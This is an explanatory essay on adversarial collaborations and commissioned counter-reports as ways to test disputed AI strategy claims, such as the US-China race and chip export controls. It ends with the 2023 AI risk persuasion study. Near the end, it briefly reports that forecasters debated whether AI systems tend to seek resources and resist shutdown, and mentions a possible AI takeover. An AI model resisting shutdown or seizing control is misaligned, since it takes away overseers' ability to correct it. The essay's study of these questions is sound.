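# Adversarial Collaborations and Commissioned Counter-Reports on Disputed Claims about AI Strategy

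## What these formats are and which claims they would test

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposed views work together after agreeing what evidence would count for each side. Psychologists developed this format to replace the exchange of hostile papers. In a commissioned counter-report, a sponsor pays qualified dissenters to write a case against an existing assessment. Its closest parallels are in intelligence work, where two teams sometimes argue the same question independently.

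Claims about AI strategy are candidates for both formats because governments already act on them. For example, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but informed people still disagree about whether the restrictions slow China down or push it to build its own chips.

### The two formats

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree on a scientific idea commit to working together towards a joint truth. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the method this way in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge. Cory Clark, who studies the method, listed its parts in slides for the American Society for Nutrition (2022): the two sides pursue the truth together, design procedures that both consider fair, commit to conditions under which their claims would count as false, and publish the results whatever they are.

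*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) is an early adversarial collaboration. It tested a dispute over how people answer questions about Linda, a fictional woman who is outspoken, bright and once cared deeply about social justice. Some students estimated how many of 100 people like her are bank tellers, and others estimated how many are bank tellers and feminists. The second number cannot exceed the first, but in earlier studies the average estimate for the second was higher. Ralph Hertwig thought that some readers took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean the two groups added together, and that the wording "and are" would remove the error. Kahneman predicted that the error would survive. Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data.

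The error persisted with the new wording in the first experiment. Hertwig then proposed dropping an unrelated category that the students had also estimated, and the error disappeared with his wording. Kahneman replied with a third experiment, which had five unrelated categories and a ranking task, and the error came back. The two men ended with different interpretations. Mellers and colleagues still counted the project a success, because they judged such work by its surprising results and new testable hypotheses rather than by agreement. They also called the method new, but had to correct this in an *Erratum* (2001) because Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already worked through a dispute in a similar way, with Edwin Locke as the third party.

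Most projects seem to end like the Linda experiments, with a deeper understanding of the problem but no clear winner. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, found that this was the usual outcome when they questioned 29 scholars from 13 projects. All 29 came from projects that had reached publication or were close to it, so the survey provides little evidence about collaborations that broke down. Occasionally, adversaries settle most of a dispute. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) recounts how Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth reconciled two findings on income and happiness. Kahneman had found that happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. Their joint analysis found the plateau only among the least happy fifth of people.

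A counter-report is one-sided by design. It needs an existing, influential assessment to challenge and authors who know the subject well enough to find the weak points. The sponsor's money matters because a dissenter may otherwise have neither the time nor the access to write more than a short critical article. The guide *Team A/Team B* describes the nearest established technique, in which two fully independent teams develop competing analyses so that neither can suppress evidence the other finds. US intelligence tried it in 1976, in the exercise that made the term "Team B" widely known. A counter-report differs in that the second team starts after the first has finished.

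### Debates, reviews, surveys and devil's advocates

Several familiar practices look similar. Three features tell them apart: who argues, whether they believe what they argue, and what they must produce together.

| Format | Who argues | Do they believe it? | What they produce together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | Holders of opposed views, often with a neutral arbiter | Yes | An agreed test and a joint publication |
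| Commissioned counter-report | Qualified dissenters, against a finished assessment | Yes | Nothing with the original authors; the dissenters write their own case |
| Ordinary debate | Two speakers or teams | Usually, though a debate does not depend on it | Nothing; the audience judges |
| Peer review | Referees, who comment on a manuscript | They give an honest opinion but need not hold a rival view | Nothing; the authors revise their own paper |
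| Expert survey | Nobody; respondents answer separately | Yes | Nothing; the organiser compiles the answers |
| Assigned devil's advocacy | A colleague who takes the role on instruction | Not necessarily | Nothing; the group hears a challenge and keeps or changes its judgment |

In a debate, each side gains by attacking the other's weakest argument. Kahneman made the same complaint about critiques and replies in journals, which he called "angry science". Some organisers have tried to fix this. In *Anti-Debate*, Boeree had the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball argue over AI regulation, then make the strongest case they could for the other's position and attack their own. This is much closer to collaboration, but it does not commit either participant to a test.

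Kahneman located the main bias at the design stage, where researchers unknowingly choose experiments likely to favour their theory. Peer review comes too late to change that choice, but an adversary who helps design the study can press for experiments that the other side would not have chosen.

A survey measures how much experts disagree but does little to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a three-year panel that collects probabilities from AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. In its early results, experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast those effects will come. An adversarial collaboration could start from a result like this.

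The devil's advocate is the hardest format to distinguish from a counter-report, since both make the best available case against a prevailing view. The role comes from the Roman Catholic Church. According to the CIA journal article *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, William Colby, then head of US intelligence, proposed a formal version for analysts after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The guide *Devil’s Advocacy* recommends the technique when there is a strong consensus and a mistake would be serious, but also when a manager wants to reaffirm a group's confidence in its judgment. The second use should concern sponsors, because they could end up paying for reassurance.

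An advocate's sincerity appears to matter. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the number and quality of solutions people produced after hearing either a sincere dissenter or someone playing the part. An earlier study of the same comparison found that a devil's advocate mostly led people to shore up the view they already held. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth says that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, whereas nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. Her evidence concerns people who face a dissenter directly, so it may only partly apply to a written report. Still, it gives a sponsor reason to look for authors who held the dissenting view before anyone offered to pay them to argue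 it.

### The vocabulary of forecasting

Adversarial collaborations about the future borrow their terms from forecasting. An everyday case is enough to introduce them.

Ana and Ben disagree about whether a new café on their street will still be open in two years. This is their ultimate question, the disagreement that the exercise should shed light on. Ana puts the probability that it will be open at 70 per cent, and Ben puts it at 30. They also need resolution criteria, the written rules and data source that decide how a forecasting question is answered. "Open" might mean that the café sells coffee to the public on 1 October 2028, under any owner, with a temporary closure for repairs counting as closed. Without such rules, Ana could claim she was right even if a sandwich shop had replaced the café.

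Two years is a long wait, so they look for a crux: a question, usually answerable sooner, whose answer would change someone's view of the ultimate question. They settle on whether the empty office block opposite finds a tenant by next summer, and both put the chance at 50 per cent. Each of them then makes two conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast is the probability a person gives to one event on the assumption that another happens. Ana gives the café 80 per cent with a tenant and 60 per cent without; Ben gives it 50 and 10. The numbers have to fit together. If U is the café's survival and C is the arrival of a tenant, then

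P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

where P(U | C) means the probability of U if C happens. For Ben this gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, which matches his first answer. Had it come to 0.45, he would have had to revise one of the four numbers. The tenant matters twice as much to Ben as to Ana: his forecast will move by 20 points when the answer arrives, hers by 10. A tenant would shrink the gap between them from 40 points to 30, and an empty building would widen it to 50.

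*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) applies the same vocabulary to the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, with cruxes that mostly resolve by 2030.

Ana and Ben might also consult a superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts in scored tournaments. A superforecaster doesn't need to know anything about cafés, so organisers often recruit specialists as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines a 2022 tournament that included both groups. A record on short-term questions is weaker evidence of skill on questions that resolve in 2050 or 2100.

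### The three disputes

The first dispute is whether the United States and China are racing towards the most capable AI. President Trump speaks as though they are, and said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (The Straits Times, *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*, 2026). Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, doubts it. In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, he suggests that China may be running on "an entirely different course", towards AI in factories and machines.

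A second dispute is whether Beijing intends to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive ability. Jacob Helberg, then a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, told Reuters in November 2024 that China was racing towards AGI. Froman reads Beijing's policies and purchasing as evidence of other priorities, and cites Eric Schmidt and Fareed Zakaria's observation that President Xi often frames AI as "application-oriented".

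The last is about chip export controls. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants them tighter to deny Chinese AI firms crucial equipment, according to The Straits Times. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called them a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese firms to develop faster. Nvidia also loses sales because of the controls.

### Which format suits which claim

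An organiser has to sort the claims in these disputes by kind before choosing a format. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a training manual for US military analysts, divides questions into preference, fact and judgment. Whether the United States ought to race is partly a matter of preference, and neither format can test that part. Judgment is too broad a category here, because it includes forecasts, causal claims and interpretations of other people's intentions. It is more useful to divide testable claims into four kinds.

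A claim about present fact already has an answer. One example is a claim about the size of the capability lag, the number of months by which the best Chinese AI model trails the best American one on a named measure. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has put the lag at perhaps three to six months, and Froman replies that nobody can be certain what such a figure means or whether it is true. A short adversarial collaboration suits this kind of claim. The two sides choose the measure and the data source together, then check the data. Once they have agreed on the measure, they may have little left to argue about.

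A forecast, such as whether a Chinese model will lead on that measure at the end of 2027, can be checked later. Adversarial collaboration works best for forecasts because both sides can commit to probabilities and name their cruxes, and the probabilities can then be scored against what happens. A counter-report is a poor fit unless its terms require the authors to give their own numbers.

Claims of cause and effect are harder to test. The claim that export controls slow China compares the actual China with one that never faced them, and nobody can observe the second. Conditional forecasts don't solve this problem, because they can be correct without showing cause. Ana may be right that the café is more likely to survive if the offices fill, even if the office workers never buy a coffee there, because a prosperous district could both attract the office tenant and sustain the café. Testing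 a causal claim calls for an adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides agree on a comparison and on the pattern each expects to find before anyone opens the data. Where an influential study has already credited the controls with an effect, a counter-report can examine the study's assumptions about what would have happened without them.

Counter-reports are most useful for claims about hidden intentions. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* notes how difficult it is to understand the intentions and capabilities of foreign actors, especially when they conceal them. There is no date by which Beijing's true aims will be known, so a forecasting question about them can't be resolved. The same speeches, budgets and plans can support rival readings, and a specialist who holds the less popular one can set it out in full in a counter-report. An adversarial collaboration can still help to a limited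 extent if its participants ask what a government determined to reach AGI first would visibly spend or build by a certain year. Even then, a government that fails to build may be unable to do so rather than unwilling.

Many claims mix these kinds. "China and the United States are racing" combines a present fact about the lag, a forecast about who will lead and an interpretation of what both governments want. If an organiser gives participants the whole claim without separating these parts, they will argue about the word "race". Asking when China will win the race presupposes that it will. The Defense Intelligence Agency warns its analysts against questions that presuppose their answers, and gives the example "Where is the WMD in Iraq?"

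### The order of the work

The organiser sets the rules, recruits participants, settles the questions, arranges the scoring and publishes the results, in that order. The rules come first because people who have accepted a test tend to discover its flaws once they dislike the result, as Kahneman found in his own experiments. In a counter-report, the rules are the terms of reference, a written brief that fixes the question, authors, access to evidence, deadline and right to publish. The organiser recruits participants before settling the questions because only the people who disagree can say what would change their minds. The scoring method must be fixed before any answers arrive. The rules should include a promise to publish, because the side that dislikes the outcome will have reason to delay.

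## Agreeing the rules before the work begins

The protocol that Mellers and colleagues published with the Linda experiments is a good base for the rules. Kahneman wrote the original version, and the three researchers added what would have made their own project go better. They had laboratory psychology in mind, so the organiser of an adversarial collaboration on AI strategy has to adapt the parts that assume an experiment.

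Everyone should sign the rules before anyone collects data. Scholars who had been through the process told Isch and colleagues that such an agreement serves "almost as a contract".

### Choosing the parties

Under the 2001 protocol, the parties choose each other. A researcher who is tempted to critique someone's paper proposes joint research instead. Several of the projects in the survey by Isch and colleagues began in much this way, and one grew out of a bet between close colleagues. The organiser of a policy dispute will usually have to recruit the parties, and needs people who sincerely hold their side's view and whom the rest of that side would accept as representatives.

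The easiest way to check that a collaborator represents a position is to look at their publication record. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested three rival claims about political belief: conservatives are more rigid than liberals, the two groups are about equally rigid, and people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. For each claim, the team included someone who had been first author on published work supporting it.

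The adversaries' temperament matters as well. Of the 29 scholars whom Isch and colleagues questioned, 27 would do another adversarial collaboration, but nine of them only under certain conditions, such as choosing the partner carefully. The scholars recommended adversaries who are curious and willing to learn from the other side. But the most open-minded member of a camp may be the least typical. Isch and colleagues suggest approaching a leading proponent's more distant collaborators if the proponent declines. They also recommend mixing senior people, who have a stake in the outcome, with junior ones, who are less committed to a theory.

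The organiser can ask a few prominent members of each camp beforehand whether they accept the person chosen to represent them. This reduces the risk that those in the losing camp will say after publication that the participant never spoke for them.

Philip Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell warned in 2009 that adversarial collaboration is "most feasible when least needed". They thought it least feasible where the camps have close ties to political actors who treat any concession as weakness. Disputes about China and chips come close to this. An organiser will probably get further with researchers who hold a view than with officials or executives whose job is to defend it.

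### Writing a joint statement of the dispute

The parties next agree on a written statement of their disagreement, which can be most of the work. Miriam Erez had found that people perform better when they help to set their own goals, while Gary Latham had found that goals assigned by someone else work just as well. In *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*, Latham, Erez and Locke (1988) compared the two laboratories' procedures and ran four experiments on the differences.

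The results differed mainly because the experimenters gave the assigned goals differently. Erez's experimenters stated the goal curtly, while Latham's explained the reason for it and encouraged people to reach it. A goal given Latham's way worked about as well as one that people had helped to set. Each researcher's results were sound for the procedure used. Neither could have found the cause alone, because neither had thought of the instructions as part of the dispute.

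Bowes and colleagues had to agree on how to measure "rigidity". Earlier researchers had measured it in dozens of ways, some of which contained political content that would tilt the result. The adversaries listed 44 measures, and each adversary independently rated all of them on criteria including quality and whether the measure was confounded with ideology. When they met to compare ratings, the only measure they all supported was how far people change a belief after seeing evidence for it.

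They then wrote 26 pairs of political statements and tested them on about 2,000 people to find pairs that favoured neither side. One pair they kept matched the claim that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents with the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. They chose the sources of the evidence in the same way, keeping organisations that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. All this care led to a narrow result, which concerns only one measure of rigidity and can be discounted by anyone who prefers one of the other 43.

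Parties who don't agree the rules first end up arguing about definitions once the data are in. In disputes about AI strategy, "lead" and "working" (as in "the controls are working") can cause as much disagreement as "race". As a simple safeguard, each side can write out the other's position and revise it until the other side will sign it.

The statement should also list what the exercise will exclude, starting with questions of preference. According to Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship*, the method is also likely to work less well when people disagree about what counts as valid evidence. A dispute over values may still contain factual claims that the parties can separate. Two people may never agree on how much economic loss a country should accept for a military advantage, but they can test how large the loss is.

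### Appointing an arbiter

The 2001 protocol recommends considering an arbiter when the theoretical differences are deep or the two laboratories work very differently. The arbiter is a colleague trusted by both sides who coordinates the project, rules on disagreements, records the predictions, and collects and controls the data. The arbiter can also write much of the joint article and has the casting vote on where to publish it.

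Bowes and colleagues divided these powers. Their moderator ran all the analyses but did not help design the studies or form the hypotheses, and so had no test of their own to defend. The moderator had also not published first-authored work in favour of any of the three claims. This seems the better arrangement for a politically sensitive dispute, although someone else must then settle disagreements over design.

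Much of an arbiter's work is less formal. The three arbiters who answered Isch and colleagues described pausing heated meetings and sometimes splitting the two sides into separate email threads so that each could negotiate without the other reading. They also chased busy people about deadlines. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which group had received which treatment.

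Some projects manage without an arbiter. In others, according to American Scientist, the adversaries agree on a referee, or an outside body such as a journal's editorial board appoints one. A sponsor who appoints the arbiter should give both sides a veto, because a side that distrusts the arbiter starts taking complaints to the sponsor or reopening settled points. If the arbiter is passive, deadlines pass without objection and the project gradually stops.

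### Recording the predictions

Each side should name in advance the results that would change its mind "at least to some extent", in the words of the 2001 protocol, and write down how it would explain a result that went against it. The arbiter keeps the record, because people tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were.

A test can support one side over the other only if the two sides predict different results. In the Linda experiments, Hertwig and Kahneman both expected the wording "bank tellers who are feminists" to remove the conjunction error, so only the wording "and are" could test their disagreement. Participants in the first experiment made the error with "who are" as well, which surprised both men and supported neither over the other.

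Cogitate, a test of two theories of consciousness, shows how hard it is to derive good predictions. According to *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), it is the largest adversarial collaboration to use experiments, and it arose partly because the two theories had developed without contact. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how a system integrates information, and its supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

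For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the Cogitate Consortium (2025) showed pictures to 256 people for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity by three methods. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Supporters of the workspace theory had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. The sustained synchronisation did not appear, and the second burst was largely missing. The results also confirmed some of each theory's predictions.

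Neither camp gave up its theory. After the researchers presented early results in 2023, 124 scholars signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the experiments had tested predictions with no logical connection to the theory's core ideas. This is a serious objection to any adversarial collaboration. The adversaries had agreed on the predictions, but other researchers did not accept that a success or a failure was much evidence for or against the theory.

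A useful record explains how the participant got from their general view to the prediction, and states how much confidence in that view they would lose if the prediction failed. Someone who believes that Beijing is racing towards AGI might predict a large rise in state spending on computing power. If the rise doesn't come, readers can check whether this person had called the prediction central or a weak sign. An organiser can spot a weak prediction early by showing the draft to members of the same camp who are not taking part, and asking whether they would stake anything on it.

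### Agreeing what each result would mean

Researchers can disagree about a result even when the prediction was precise. Kahneman wrote that two of the Linda experiments had "conclusively rejected" the idea that the wording caused the error. Hertwig thought it was too early to say that the wording played no part, and pointed to the unrelated categories. Without these categories, the average estimate was 21 in 100 for bank tellers and 22 for the combined group. With five of them, the estimate for bank tellers fell to 14, while the estimate for the combined group was 23. Hertwig concluded that a researcher could make the error appear or disappear by choosing the categories.

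Later evidence has gone mostly against the wording explanation. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) repeated part of the work with 1,032 people. It found the error in the Linda story and no evidence that ambiguous wording caused it. But it did not find the error in a companion story about a man named James, so the dispute is not settled.

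Under the 2001 protocol, the parties accept in advance that the initial study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose one more. This gives someone who dislikes a result a legitimate way to act on objections that occur to them in hindsight, and the limit of one study each prevents an endless series. The limit worked in the Linda case, where all three researchers could easily imagine more experiments but still stopped.

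Bowes and colleagues planned to weigh the evidence together once they had the results, rather than set in advance the smallest difference that would count as important. They considered any exact cut-off arbitrary and found no suitable benchmark in earlier research. Some of them stated their expectations as effect sizes, while others described general patterns.

Across their two preregistered studies, 6,181 participants rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence in its favour and rated it again. In one study liberals moved 20.4 points towards the evidence on average and conservatives 17.7. In the other the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views also tended to move a little less, though this was clear in the first study on only one of three measures of extremism. The adversaries agreed that the effects were very small and that broad claims of a strong link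 between ideology and belief updating were probably unwarranted.

This was a sensible joint conclusion, but the rules did nothing to ensure it. With a gap of two or three points, one camp could say that conservatives are more rigid and another that the groups hardly differ. The adversaries had a reason to find common wording because they were writing a paper together. Participants in a policy dispute also answer to their own audiences, so they would be wise to agree in advance how large a difference must be to matter.

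For example, two analysts might disagree about whether a Chinese model will take the lead within five years. On the measure they have chosen, the capability lag is now seven months, and they will measure it again in a year. Before they begin, each writes down the probability he or she would give after every possible result:

| Lag after one year | Analyst who expects China to take the lead (now 70%) | Analyst who doubts it (now 20%) |
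|---|---|---|
| Under 4 months | 80% | 35% |
| 4 to 9 months | 70% | 20% |
| Over 9 months | 45% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but a table like this is useful before any data arrive. The analysts are now 50 points apart, and even the result that narrows the gap most would leave them 35 points apart. So they know from the start that this test can't settle their dispute, and they may decide to look for a better one.

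Without such a table, a side that loses can reinterpret its prediction. The clearest sign is a condition in the final text that nobody wrote down at the start, such as "we only meant models released to the public". Participants may do this without noticing. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) points out that even scientists who understand confirmation bias often fail to overcome it. None of the scholars who answered Isch and colleagues said that the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed position enough. The arbiter should print each original prediction next to the side's final comment on it, so that readers can see any change.

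### Fixing the rights to publish and to dissent

Under the 2001 protocol, everyone agrees at the outset to co-author a single article. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the conclusions that both sides accept. If important disagreements remain, each participant adds a separate discussion of a length agreed in advance. An author who wants to say more can tell readers in a footnote where to find the rest.

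The protocol also covers what happens if a participant withdraws. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one of the original parties, provided that the article explains what happened. This removes most of the advantage of refusing to sign. Isch and colleagues found one project whose members gave up on a joint article and published separate papers. Warning signs that a party may withdraw are slow replies to drafts and requests for new analyses that begin only after the results come in. The protocol sets deadlines because "delay is likely to breed discord".

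A journal editor who asks for major revisions can undo wording that took the adversaries months to agree on, so under the protocol they warn editors about this. Isch and colleagues recommend registered reports, which a journal accepts based on their methods before anyone collects data. For work on AI strategy, the publisher may be a think tank or the sponsor itself. The sponsor should then promise in writing to publish, and should have no right to edit the dissents.

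The rules also need a procedure for departures from the plan. Bowes and colleagues lost one pair of statements from their second study through a computer error, and they changed one detail of their preregistered statistical model. They disclosed both changes and reran the first study's analysis without the lost pair, finding that the results changed little. In a tenser project either change could look like manipulation, so the parties should agree beforehand who approves a departure and where the article will report it.

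### Using AI to help design the test

Much of the early work is reading what the two sides have published and working out where they differ. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues gave part of this work to large language models. The dispute was about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures.

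Rasha Kardosh and her colleagues showed displays of Black and White faces to White Americans. When a quarter of the faces were Black, participants overestimated that share by more than they did when a quarter were White. The researchers attributed the difference to Black people being a minority in American society. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, suspected a visual cause, because darker faces stand out more against a white background. When they repeated the experiment on white and black backgrounds, the pattern depended on the background. They also found a similar pattern with light and dark grey discs, which have no social meaning. The exchange ended after Kardosh's team published a reply with its own replication.

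The language models extracted and organised the competing claims, which helped the team identify the central disagreements. The models also generated initial designs for experiments, which the human researchers refined into two preregistered experiments. These varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' own communities. This separates the two explanations because, if only brightness mattered, a participant's community should make no difference.

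People generally overestimated the number of minority faces, and more so when the group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps were closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare their project with an adversarial collaboration without AI help. The convergence may owe more to a well-chosen experiment than to how the team chose it. They suggest that an AI system can make such projects easier to start and make them feel fairer by acting as an impartial observer. Both suggestions are plausible, but a single project can't establish either.

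A tool that sorts the claims of two camps may also miss explanations that neither camp offers. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) respond to another group of researchers, who think that people unsure of a group's size shift their estimates towards the size they expect groups to be. Kardosh and Sklar accept that this probably contributes to the overestimation.

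*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) replaces the human adversaries with AI agents, each defending a theory that has a working mathematical model. The system finds where the models' predictions diverge, and the agents propose experiments to test those differences. The system then selects the experiment with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories the most. An experiment scores zero if every theory predicts the same result. After each result, the system updates the probability of each theory and the agents argue again. The researchers tested the system on data generated by known models, so there was a correct answer to recover. No such answer is available for a dispute about Beijing's intentions, and few claims about AI strategy come with a model precise enough for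 this calculation.

In an AI policy dispute, participants may also doubt that the system is neutral. Anthropic's chief executive campaigns for tighter export controls, so an opponent of the controls could reasonably object to using an Anthropic model as the impartial observer. Supporters of the controls would have a similar objection to a Chinese model. The organiser could run models from several companies and have each side approve the summary of its own position before anyone designs a test. A side in a hurry can easily approve a bland summary that leaves out its best argument, and the omission tends to be noticed only when that side objects to the finished design.

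### When no experiment is possible

Nobody can assign export controls to some countries and not others as an experiment, so the parties have to rely on historical records or forecasts.

An adversarial collaboration may not need a new experiment. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) used existing data to reconcile two findings on income and happiness. With Mellers as the neutral referee, Killingsworth and Kahneman agreed on a hypothesis that could explain both findings. They proposed that the plateau Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010, at about $75,000 a year, might exist only in an unhappy minority. They then looked for it in Killingsworth's data and found it in the least happy fifth of people, at about $100,000. They also found that the earlier study had missed this because its questions measured unhappiness well but drew the most positive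 answers from too many people to distinguish the happy from the very happy.

The parties may have already seen the records, and a prediction about familiar data is worth less than one about data nobody has opened. To avoid this, the arbiter can hold back part of a dataset, or the parties can write their predictions before the next release of official statistics. The parties should also list in advance the sources they will accept. If a participant introduces a new dataset after the results are known, readers should ask how many others that person looked at first.

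Forecasts avoid that problem because nobody has seen the outcome, but they change the protocol. The parties state their predictions as probabilities, and conditional forecasts replace the agreement about what each result would mean. Resolution criteria replace the measuring procedure used in a laboratory. The arbiter no longer collects data and mainly decides how a question resolves when events don't fit its wording. That can happen years later, so the rules should name a successor to the arbiter. They should also provide for publishing twice, once when the forecasts are made and again when the answers are known. The 2023 study of AI risk is the fullest trial of this approach so far.

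The right to propose one more study is harder to preserve in forecasting, because an experimenter who dislikes a result can run a modified version within months, while a forecaster has to write a new question and wait. A forecasting question can also resolve correctly without teaching anyone anything, for instance because a company renamed its product. If both sides agree that the answer is technically right but neither changes its view, the question was probably flawed.

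Even records and forecasts will not settle some disputes, because the two sides accept the same evidence but disagree about how to interpret it. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* offers a five-step template for disputes that experiments cannot readily resolve. *Realism about the external world* (2026) applies the template to a question in philosophy, and warns that it is much harder to "pry a theorist from their theory" without an experiment. It also reports finding no earlier article in a philosophy journal that used a rigorous adversarial strategy, so an organiser who takes this route will have very few examples to learn from.

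## Running the collaboration: the 2023 study of AI risk

The 2023 study grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had failed to bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of deliberation. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers, and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments as well as to be accurate.

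The median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent, and of human extinction from AI at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. Experts were more pessimistic about every extinction risk, but the gap was much larger for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much, though they often agreed about the near future. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

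Some readers doubted that the tournament had given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other questions, was too short to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird wrote that comments and messages dwindled as the tournament went on.

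Rosenberg and colleagues designed the follow-up partly to check these criticisms. They ran it in April and May 2023 and published a long report in March 2024 and a journal version in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The study was much smaller than the tournament and dealt only with AI. The researchers had chosen the tournament's questions themselves, but this time they asked participants to find the cruxes.

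### Recruiting the two sides

The study had 22 participants, 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned". The researchers recruited the skeptics from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent. They also looked for well-argued forecasts and a collaborative manner. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field.

For the concerned group, the researchers wanted good communicators who would probably put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. Several of the people they chose had strong public track records in short-term forecasting.

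The ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Human extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse" would both count. A collapse is unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

### Eight weeks of work

The researchers asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The skeptics also had preparatory reading, including *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most of the skeptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

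Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum. Moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for possible cruxes. Moderators steered about 35 of these one-hour calls.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent roughly ten minutes on each. The researchers then wrote four questions with more rigorous resolution criteria, about AI regulation, dangerous capabilities, deadly incidents caused by AI, and very fast economic growth. Participants spent about an hour on each of these and explained their reasoning.

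This method saves participants time, because they spend long hours only on questions that have already shown some promise. But a good idea can be dropped because someone worded it badly. For example, both groups cared whether AI systems would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals, but a quick question about published demonstrations of this tendency made no difference to the median person in either group. One participant called his own answer "essentially meaningless" because everything depended on who would judge the demonstrations.

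### How the forecasts changed

The two groups ended the study almost as far apart as they had begun. These are their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

| Group and date | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

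Nearly all the movement came from the concerned side, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised them. Five skeptics raised theirs, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typo. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it would be wrong to say they became more worried as a group.

The discussions explain little of the fall in the concerned side's forecasts. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the study began, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk more seriously. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts gave this shift in attitudes as their reason. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that would fall short of it, and the sixth gave no reason. A comparison group that made the same forecasts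 on the same dates, without joining the discussions, would have helped separate the effect of the arguments from that of the news.

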